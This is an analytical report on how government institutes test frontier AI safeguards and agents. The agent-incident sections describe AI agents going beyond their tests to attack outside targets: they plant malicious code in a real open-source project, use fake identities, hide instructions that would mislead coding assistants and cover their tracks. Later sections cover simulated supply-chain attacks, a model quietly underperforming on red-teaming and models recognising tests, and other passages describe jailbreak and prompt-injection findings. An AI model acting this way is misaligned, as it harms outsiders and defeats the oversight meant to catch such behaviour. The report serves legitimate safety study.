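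Anthropic says it had patched the problem with false notes and restructured its safeguards after the encoded jailbreak, and was still using the automated attack to improve its defences. It also says that, after other improvements, its filters could block disguised content "regardless of encoding method". That claim is probably too strong, because there are endless ways to encode a message and Anthropic published no test results to support it.

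### What the testers could see

An ordinary user sees only whether the product answers or refuses. The two companies gave the government testers much more.

| What the testers received | From | How it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased versions of the safeguards | Both | They could find faults before the public could use them |
| Models without some or all of their protections | Both | They could develop an attack first and then adapt it to each defence |
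| Detailed rules on forbidden content | Both | They could concentrate on the most important requests |
| Details of how the safeguards work | Both | They could look for weak points instead of guessing |
| The monitor's written reasoning | OpenAI | They could see why it had allowed or blocked an answer |
| The filters' scores | Anthropic | They could tell whether a failed attack was getting closer |
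| A list of known weaknesses | Anthropic | They could avoid repeating old work |
| Testing without account bans | OpenAI | They could keep going after setting off warnings |

The scores matter because they show a tester whether the last change helped, for example when the score falls from 0.9 to 0.7. An attacker who learns only that a message was blocked has to guess what to change. The absence of bans matters because when OpenAI ran two days of other testers' conversations through its normal enforcement process, its staff banned every tester who had been active.

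OpenAI also hired or invited other groups to attack GPT-5's biology safeguards and published their results in its safety report. Most of these groups had a view of the product closer to a customer's.

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 people with doctorates in biology, using the programming interface | About 380 hours | 46 possible jailbreaks, three of them with practically useful information, which the monitor would have blocked |
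| FAR.AI, a research organisation, using the programming interface | 80 hours | One possible way past the monitoring, but with much worse answers |
| Participants on Gray Swan's public testing platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 good reports of jailbreaks; the monitor would have blocked 58 of 60 examples that OpenAI reviewed, and the other two were grading errors |
| UK AISI, with non-public access | Hours not published | One jailbreak that got past every layer |

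This is the best public evidence that deeper access leads to more serious findings, but the comparison doesn't control for skill or time. UK AISI's team may have been more skilled, and it had been studying OpenAI's safeguards since May, while FAR.AI had a week.

Even so, some findings clearly depended on access. Nobody with an ordinary account could have found faults in safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet released. An outsider would probably have taken much longer to find the jailbreak that beat every layer of GPT-5's safeguards, and would have risked a ban. The US centre found the takeover of ChatGPT Agent in the public product, so an outsider could perhaps have found it too, but the centre's team had already used its early access to learn how the system worked.

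Deeper access also makes a test less realistic. OpenAI points out that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for a real attacker to find. That is a good reason to block the easiest attacks first, but not a reason to ignore the others.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. It also proposes three levels of access.

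| Level | Model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Black-box": testers send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | Small updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | "Grey-box": testers also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Substantial | Large increases in ability |
| 3 | "White-box": testers can examine the model's internal activity in full and train it further | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the test |

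They argue that limited access causes testers to miss dangerous abilities. It can also lead testers to exaggerate a danger, because they lack the time or context to check a surprising result. Their paper reviews existing research and company practice, and does not measure how many more faults a team finds at each level of access.

By these definitions, the companies shared information more freely than they gave access to the models. Reading a model's written reasoning and using a version without refusals both count as black-box access. Neither company's account mentions letting the testers examine a model's internal activity. OpenAI later called a similar arrangement "grey box", but it was referring to the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policies and live feedback from its filters. Testers who are promised grey-box access could therefore get quite different things under different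 agreements.

The time available for testing varies just as much. UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biology safeguards for months, but Charnock and colleagues note that the institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model. A week is enough time to run prepared tests, but probably not enough for several rounds of attacks and repairs.

Companies have sensible reasons to limit testers' access. A leaked description of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers, and a dishonest tester could misuse a model that has no safeguards. Testers can sometimes work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it produces. Those who work with several competing companies may accidentally carry useful knowledge from one to another. Supervising testers also takes time from staff who may already be busy with a release.

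Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of everything a tester opens, and secure rooms on company premises. A controlled interface can also let testers study how a model works internally without giving them a copy of the model. These measures seem reasonable for a small number of government testers, especially since UK AISI already handles classified and commercially secret material. They would be harder to extend to hundreds of outside researchers.

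### Patches, redesigns and retraining

Companies use the word "fix" for several kinds of repair, which differ in how much they protect against the next attack.

A patch fixes one known vulnerability. OpenAI patched ChatGPT Agent within a day, and Anthropic's correction for false notes was also a patch. Patches are quick and usually easy to check, because the tester can repeat the old attack, but a slightly different attack may still work.

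A change of design is meant to deal with a whole family of attacks. Anthropic's restructuring after the encoded jailbreak is the clearest example from 2025. OpenAI made a similar change for GPT-5.6 in 2026, when it added filters that check the model's internal activity for signs of a cyberattack. A redesign can stop attacks that nobody has tried yet, so to check it, testers need to invent new attacks of the same kind as well as repeating the old one.

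Developers can train either a filter or the model itself. In 2025 OpenAI trained some of its filters further to correct weaknesses UK AISI had found. For GPT-6 Astra it used new training techniques to make the model more likely to refuse forbidden hacking requests. Training can improve a model's response to requests it has never seen, but it can also make the system refuse harmless ones. On difficult tests in 2025, about 35% of the content OpenAI's biology monitor flagged was acceptable. OpenAI had chosen to accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous answers.

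OpenAI's procedure for faults found after release can involve all these repairs. Staff confirm that they can reproduce the jailbreak and that the existing systems missed it. They then patch the automated systems, update the company's rules and tests, and decide whether the model needs more training. The procedure is sensible, but OpenAI's own staff carry out every step.

The public record on outside checks is patchy.

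| Product and fault | Repair | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent: takeover attack | Patch within one business day | No published retest by the US centre |
| ChatGPT Agent: seven universal biology attacks | Patches for all seven | Four rounds with UK AISI, with more testing planned |
| GPT-5: one attack past every layer | Patch in progress when OpenAI published its safety report | UK AISI judged the safeguards stronger overall, but nobody published a result for this attack |
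| Claude filters: several kinds of attack | Patches, a redesign and other improvements | Government testers continued their work, but nobody published results for each fault |
| GPT-5.5: universal hacking jailbreak | Several updates | UK AISI could not verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6: universal hacking jailbreaks | Measures against the specific attacks | UK AISI expected to find similar ones |

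In 2026, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but according to its safety report, a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented UK AISI from checking the final set-up. The updates may well have worked, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's word, which outside testing was supposed to avoid.

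A fix that stops one attack can also leave the system vulnerable to others. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the best attack it found initially got the model to complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on. After further work on the safeguards, that fell to zero. But UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours.

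For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that old faults had not returned. Software companies do this routinely, and it is worth doing for AI too, because fixing one fault can bring back another. Rerunning old attacks works best alongside new ones from people who did not build the defence.

### How long safeguards hold out

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading AI systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system and more than seven hours in the newer one, about a 40-fold increase. But UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

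The UK government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, which makes it sound more general than it is. The institute compared only two systems, did not name them, and chose one of the best-defended kinds of misuse. The expert found and used an already public weakness in the older system, but needed a new jailbreak for the newer one. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from fixing a well-known weakness that the older system's developer should have fixed anyway.

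The time is also how long an expert took, and UK AISI expects that a beginner would need far longer to develop a similar attack. That helps prevent most kinds of misuse, but a beginner may not have to develop an attack if an expert has published one.

Protection varied widely between systems and subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's work, Davies said jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, and their developers cannot patch copies that other people already have.

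More capable models did not reliably have better safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a test of general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much work companies put into their defences. This supports the case for cooperation, because it suggests companies can make safeguards much stronger if they choose to.

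The 2026 results do not show another 40-fold increase. Testers took six hours to beat GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards and often beat GPT-5.6's within hours. These results are not directly comparable with the biology figures, because many hacking requests look the same whether they come from a criminal or a defender, so they are harder to filter. Testers also have better tools than they did in 2025. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such tools spread, expert hours will become a less useful measure of how hard an attack is, because computers will do more of the work.

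A safeguard that eventually fails can still be useful. If breaking it takes an expert several hours, that will deter many people and give the company time to notice those who try. On the most capable models, good safeguards can also delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", and it is a more realistic goal than an unbreakable system.

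### How well cooperation works

The 2025 cases are good evidence that government testers can find serious faults that companies have missed. OpenAI had already tested ChatGPT Agent internally and paid attention to prompt injections, but the US centre still found a way to take it over. Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards because of what government testers found.

These cases are much weaker evidence about how often cooperation leads to a lasting fix, because the companies chose which ones to publish and how to describe them. The government bodies added little detail. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* praises the access it received but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST, the US centre's parent agency, does the same.

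Press coverage was not an independent check either. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* relies mainly on the two posts for its account of the faults. It also reports that OpenAI's engineers initially dismissed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent as useless, whereas OpenAI attributes that judgement to the US centre's team. OpenAI's version is probably right because it is the original source, but neither government body has published an account that would settle the matter.

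To OpenAI's credit, its safety reports include some unflattering results, such as the unfinished patch for GPT-5 and the failed check on GPT-5.5. Anthropic's 2025 post doesn't mention any repair that failed or any report the company decided not to act on. There may have been none, but companies rarely publish such failures.

No public source compares the number of faults reported with the number corrected. OpenAI writes that "some" of UK AISI's dozen or more reports led to engineering changes, some to better enforcement and some to more training. That statement would be true whether OpenAI had fixed all of them or only half. The companies also don't say how long each repair took, except for the one-day fix, which they had an incentive to mention because it was fast.

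A broader study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), ran into the same difficulty. It scored 16 companies on voluntary promises they made from 2023 onwards, which included outside red-teaming and sharing information with governments. The average score was 53%, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. A low score could mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing any evidence, and the White House had no system for finding out which. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to publish evidence that others can verify.

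There are good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret. OpenAI withholds details of prompt injection attacks to avoid giving future attackers "a roadmap". UK AISI does not publish details of its most dangerous test tasks, and says its trends report is not meant to compare particular companies. Naming companies might also make them less willing to hand over their models. This is a weaker reason, because customers have a legitimate interest in knowing which products are poorly defended. Wang and colleagues add that a company may not have the right to publish information it has shared with a government or another company.

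None of these reasons prevents the companies or the institutes from publishing how many serious faults the testers reported, how many the company repaired, how long the repairs took and how many repairs the testers confirmed. Attackers might learn that some faults were still open, but UK AISI has already said publicly that it found a way into every system it tested.

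## Agents that attacked real systems during tests, and the UK's follow-up test

In July 2026, during a routine hacking test at UK AISI, an AI agent turned from its simulated target to real people on the internet. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. The institute paused its riskiest tests and tightened its procedures. It also designed a simulated test of whether a model would also target outsiders, and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September. GPT-6 Astra attacked the simulated outsiders in a substantial minority of runs.

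### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The July test compared a new cyber range with an older one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, explains that testers put seven models through a total of 122 runs on the two ranges. They switched off the developers' filters against hacking and gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Both were common practice in capability tests. In ten runs, agents used the internet to act against real people or organisations.

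| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent between 25 and 28 July, rather than separate attacks.

That agent was trying to plant malicious code in an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because the code reaches everyone who installs the software. The agent researched the project's maintainers, proposed a change that contained the code, and used several fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, names the project as myNetwork. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University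 of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change would install malware. The agent then edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and used another fake account to discredit Demir. The maintainer rejected the code.

According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, the agent also emailed malware to two people and hid instructions in a post on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to trick AI coding assistants into merging the code automatically. It left public notes for other agents working on the same challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Risky Bulletin says this is probably how GPT-5.6 Sol became involved. If so, the ten runs are not all independent evidence of the same tendency.

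On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the activity had started three days earlier and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledges that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

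### Why it happened

UK AISI explains the agents' behaviour as an attempt to finish the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable without going beyond the task, and the institute thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

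The rules also had a gap. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but it did not tell them to leave the rest of the internet alone or to avoid deceiving people. Until then, the institute had seen no clear need to spell this out to models already trained to behave well. The gap was the institute's mistake, but the behaviour was also a fault in the model, because a person hired to test one company's security would know without being told that they should not attack anyone else.

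How serious the fault is depends on what the agents believed was real, and the institute's evidence on that is mixed. An agent that knowingly deceives a real maintainer is much more worrying than one that mistakes GitHub for part of the exercise.

Scientific American reports that OpenAI said the tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", and that Anthropic called for shared standards on how testers build and secure their environments. OpenAI's statement is true, since the public does not get these models with the filters off. But developers and testers do run models this way, and UK AISI now sees such internal use as a source of risk in itself. The institute said it would ask METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the incident independently.

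### Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

*AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed incidents in which their models broke free of their constraints during hacking tests. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) traces that incident to difficult problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. So in both the American and the British case, agents went outside the exercise while working on tasks they found very hard.

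More disclosures came on the same day as the British one. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two outside testers had found models trying to compromise other people's systems in July, sometimes successfully. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an agent broke into a real website in one of the cases OpenAI disclosed. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* describes a case at Irregular, the security company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra, where a configuration error gave the models unintended internet access. A day later, Reuters cited a report in The Information that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

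Headlines about AI agents "escaping" describe some of these cases more accurately than others. At UK AISI, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access because they judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and they did not reassess that risk quickly enough as the models improved. No agent broke out of its isolated test system or attacked the institute's own computers.

### Pausing and restarting the riskiest tests

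After the incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing that week. The NCSC had helped with the security work. The pause had a drawback, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for hacking, while those tests were paused.

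Before restarting, the institute made the three changes it had promised. It stopped giving testers internet access by default, so they must now justify it each time. It added live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task. It also now designs tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and limits in advance what the model could do.

The redesign was also meant to include checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. These checks are sensible, given the problems the faulty prompts caused in July, but they are hard to apply to a range with no planted route, such as Zero Energy. Cutting off the internet there was therefore an important protection, because a model that ran out of legitimate ideas could not reach anyone outside.

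### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated world

To provide targets for its test of whether a model will attack strangers, UK AISI used Petri, a tool in which other AI models simulate the whole environment. When the agent types a command or opens a web page, another model writes a plausible response, and the agent acts on that response. No command reaches a real computer, and the software projects and their maintainers are invented.

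The scenarios resembled the July incident. GPT-6 Astra had to complete a difficult hacking exercise, previous attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The testers again switched off the filters against hacking. These conditions make bad behaviour more likely, so the results are not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra attacks strangers in ordinary use.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, reported that the model attacked outside targets more often than its predecessors. GPT-6 Astra carried out full supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). GPT-5.5 never completed one, though AISI ran fewer tests on it.

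In a typical run, GPT-6 Astra chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it, and created fake identities to submit the code for review. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first to build trust. It also posted supportive comments from other fake accounts and argued against security reviews that had correctly identified the danger. This closely resembles what Mythos 5, a model built by a different company, did in July.

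OpenAI's system card, published with the model on 3 September, reports that GPT-6 Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, which is lower than the 29.2% figure. The two figures may come from different sets of scenarios or different versions of the model. A stricter definition in the system card is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 29.2% counts only full attacks. Both rates are far too high for an agent that people might leave to work alone with internet access, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat 29.2% as a fixed property of the model.

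In a group of runs where the behaviour was especially likely, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning always included a discussion of what was in scope. The model asked for permission in 81% of cases. The only reply it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 27% of cases it went ahead anyway. In some of these, it had noted that no human wrote the message. Its justifications included that the attack would do no harm, that no rule forbade it, and that no other route was left.

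The automated reply, "Use your best judgement", makes this result a little harder to interpret because it neither gave nor refused permission. There might have been far fewer attacks if the reply had been "no". But people who leave an agent running overnight give it no answer at all, so a model that treats an unclear reply as permission is a real problem.

### What happens when the rules are explicit

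UK AISI then repeated the test with clearer limits on the task.

| Runs compared | Limits left vague | Limits made clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison in OpenAI's system card | 60 of 499 (12%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| The ten scenarios most likely to trigger attacks, as reported by Constantin | 26 of 50 (52%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |

A clearer instruction removed most of the attacks in both comparisons. This is useful to anyone who runs agents, since a sentence is easy to add to a prompt. It also suggests that much of the problem lies in how GPT-6 Astra fills gaps in its instructions, because a model that would attack outsiders regardless of its instructions would not have responded so strongly.

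The institute picked the scenarios behind the remaining 8% because they brought out the behaviour, so a higher rate than the 0.4% is to be expected. The wording of the new instructions may also matter. The instruction in the first comparison ruled out internet use more explicitly, while the one in the second made anything not listed out of scope, which leaves more to interpretation.

Even 0.4% would matter if many people ran such agents. How well a written rule works also depends on who writes it, and even UK AISI, which employs specialists in this work, left the most important rule out of its July prompt.

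### What OpenAI did with the result

OpenAI knew about the finding before it released GPT-6 Astra, and it openly published the main figures on release day even though the result was unflattering. But its summary of the British test gave no figures for earlier models, so readers didn't learn that the new model had done worse than GPT-5.6 Sol until UK AISI published the comparison 25 days later.

For the test, the institute had switched off protections that are in the product customers use. OpenAI's filters are supposed to block unsanctioned hacking. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misbehaviour whenever a customer has it use tools, with a system adapted from its internal monitoring. OpenAI requires a behaviour test before it widens internal access, and its internal monitors can alert people who can stop the work.

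These measures could well stop an attack like the simulated ones, but they are weak evidence that the British finding led to a fix. They catch the behaviour without removing the model's tendency towards it, and OpenAI links its internal controls to the Hugging Face incident and the model's hacking ability, not to that finding.

Retesting the behaviour of a later version would be better evidence. In December, AISI published a test of GPT-6.2 Astra, but it was a capability test with no outsiders for the model to attack, so it does not provide that evidence.

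### Opposite results from two tests

GPT-6 Astra looked much better in OpenAI's own tests. In one, the company took the hardest problems in ExploitGym and added an easier target in a nearby system that the model was not allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI concluded that the new model was better at staying within its authorised scope.

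UK AISI's test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Both results can be right because the tests gave the models different opportunities to take unauthorised actions. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, and GPT-6 Astra may have learned to leave nearby systems alone but not a software project elsewhere on the internet. UK AISI's result supports OpenAI's caveat that its own result of zero covers only two planted services and does not show that the model would respect every boundary.

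For this reason, a behaviour test is harder to generalise from than a capability test. A model that behaves well in one situation may still behave badly in the next. UK AISI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would sabotage AI safety research and found no cases. But in November, OpenAI found the model quietly underperforming on such work, including red-teaming, and the company's monitors mostly missed it, according to *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026).

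### Models that recognise a test

Another difficulty is that GPT-6 Astra often suspected that UK AISI's scenarios were simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. They usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests or simulations.

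| Setting | Model | Runs in which the reasoning showed awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Real coding work at OpenAI | Several models | 0.76% |
| Simulated continuation of that work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated continuation of that work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo Research's deception tests, very high effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo Research's deception tests, very high effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
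| Apollo Research's deception tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

OpenAI produced the coding figures with an unusually realistic method. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to AI agents, removed the last step of each conversation, and had the new model write that step while another AI model simulated the tools. To check the realism, OpenAI had a judge model pick the real version from each pair of real and simulated versions. The judge wrongly picked GPT-6 Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, when 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Even so, GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

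Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra. In one of its scenarios, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo rightly said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model was so often aware of being tested and the testing time was so short.

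### Why awareness can push a result up or down

A model that is aware of being tested can look safer than it is, because it may behave well only when it expects to be graded. Volkswagen's cars similarly ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if it attacks because it has worked out that the victims are invented. Testers cannot tell from the overall rate alone which has happened.

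An invented example shows how far apart the possibilities are. Suppose a model carries out attacks in 30% of test runs, takes the setting to be fake in half of them, and mistakes 5% of real situations for fake ones.

| | Attack rate when the setting seems fake | Attack rate when it seems real | Rate in the test | Rate in real situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that attacks only if it thinks nothing is real | 60% | 0% | 30% | 3% |
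| Model that behaves better if it suspects a test | 10% | 50% | 30% | 48% |

The test result is the average of the two attack rates, because each applies to half the runs. In real situations, the first rate applies 5% of the time and the second 95%, so the second model's overall attack rate would be 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 50%, or 48%. A model that scores 30% on the test can therefore be fairly safe in real use or very dangerous.

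UK AISI is mainly worried that the first pattern may apply to GPT-6 Astra. If the model attacks only when it correctly identifies the setting as simulated, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real one. The institute was running follow-up experiments on this when OpenAI published the system card.

The first pattern is less reassuring than it seems, because models make mistakes about what is real. In earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted on that belief. An agent can also be right that it is in a test but wrong that everyone it meets is part of the test. Mythos 5 was in a test in July, but the maintainer on GitHub was a real person outside it.

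### Checking a simulation against reality

Testers can compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, as OpenAI did for its simulated coding work. GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Test awareness stated in the models' reasoning therefore does not explain the improvement.

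A model could still suspect that it is being tested without writing that down. GPT-6 Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning, and it can do harder tasks without writing any reasoning at all. It was also able to underperform on a test without getting caught when OpenAI instructed it to. If later models mention tests less often, the tests may have become more realistic, or the models may only have stopped writing down their suspicions. OpenAI is investigating methods for examining a model's internal activity, which would help to show which explanation is right.

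The July incident allows a rough comparison between simulated and real behavior for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model acted against real targets in 1 of 35 runs in July, or about 3%, and completed attacks in 6.3% of simulated runs. These rates are compatible, but the agreement is weak evidence because one case in 35 runs fits any true rate from nearly zero to about 15%. The July count also included any unsanctioned action, while the simulated figure covers only full attacks, and the agent in the real run may have followed another agent's notes. No such comparison is possible for GPT-6 Astra, which had the higher simulated rate, because it took no part in the July test.

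## Testing DeepSeek and other Chinese models without their developers' help

Britain and America have announced no testing agreements that cover Chinese companies, but the US centre has tested Chinese models. It could do so because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI let anyone download their models' weights, the trained numbers that make a model work. Testers can look for faults in such models without permission, but getting the faults corrected is much harder.

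### What the US centre tested and found

The centre, then called CAISI, published the first evaluation on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required the centre to study Chinese models. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

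The centre also built simulated agents on these models and hid malicious instructions in the material the agents read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

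DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though the rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 repeated such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2–3% for the American models. Language mattered even more for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model that CAISI tested that November. It agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a buyer who tried it only in English would miss most of the problem. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek test, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

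The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 covered only capability and cost. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. The gap was uneven across benchmarks, as the results from six of the nine show.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 46% | 71% |
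| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

To turn such scores into months, the centre adapted a statistical method from school exams, item response theory. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

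*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. The centre then rescales the abilities so that each extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

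The centre weighted five subjects equally. The lag would have been shorter if the centre had given more weight to mathematics, where V4 Pro beat the two-month-old Opus 4.6 on all three tests.

The benchmarks DeepSeek chose also made the lag look like about two months. The centre had committed to its tests before it saw the results, and it used two private sets of questions. V4 Pro may have been trained on some of the public questions, which would explain why it did worse on the private ones. But the public science and mathematics tests are also nearly too easy for all these models, which would hide a real gap between them.

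GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and on hacking it matched Opus 4.6, then four months old. It still trailed well behind the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, where models turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

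GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek had. The testers used whichever of 31 publicly available attacks worked best in each situation, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system then tailored new attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no such purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than the other Chinese models. The testers graded the biology answers on how willing and detailed they were, not on whether they were correct, so the results are weak evidence of how much the answers would help an attacker. The assessment did not test political content.

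### Running a model on one's own servers

The centre downloaded DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the developers could not see the questions or set a deadline. Other researchers can repeat the public tests on the same weights years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time.

Testers who download a model's weights can also remove its refusals without the developer's help, either by retraining the model or by abliteration, which suppresses the internal activity behind refusals. CAISI chose not to test any model altered in these ways, and it acknowledges that its results on harmful requests are therefore a lower bound on what a determined user could get.

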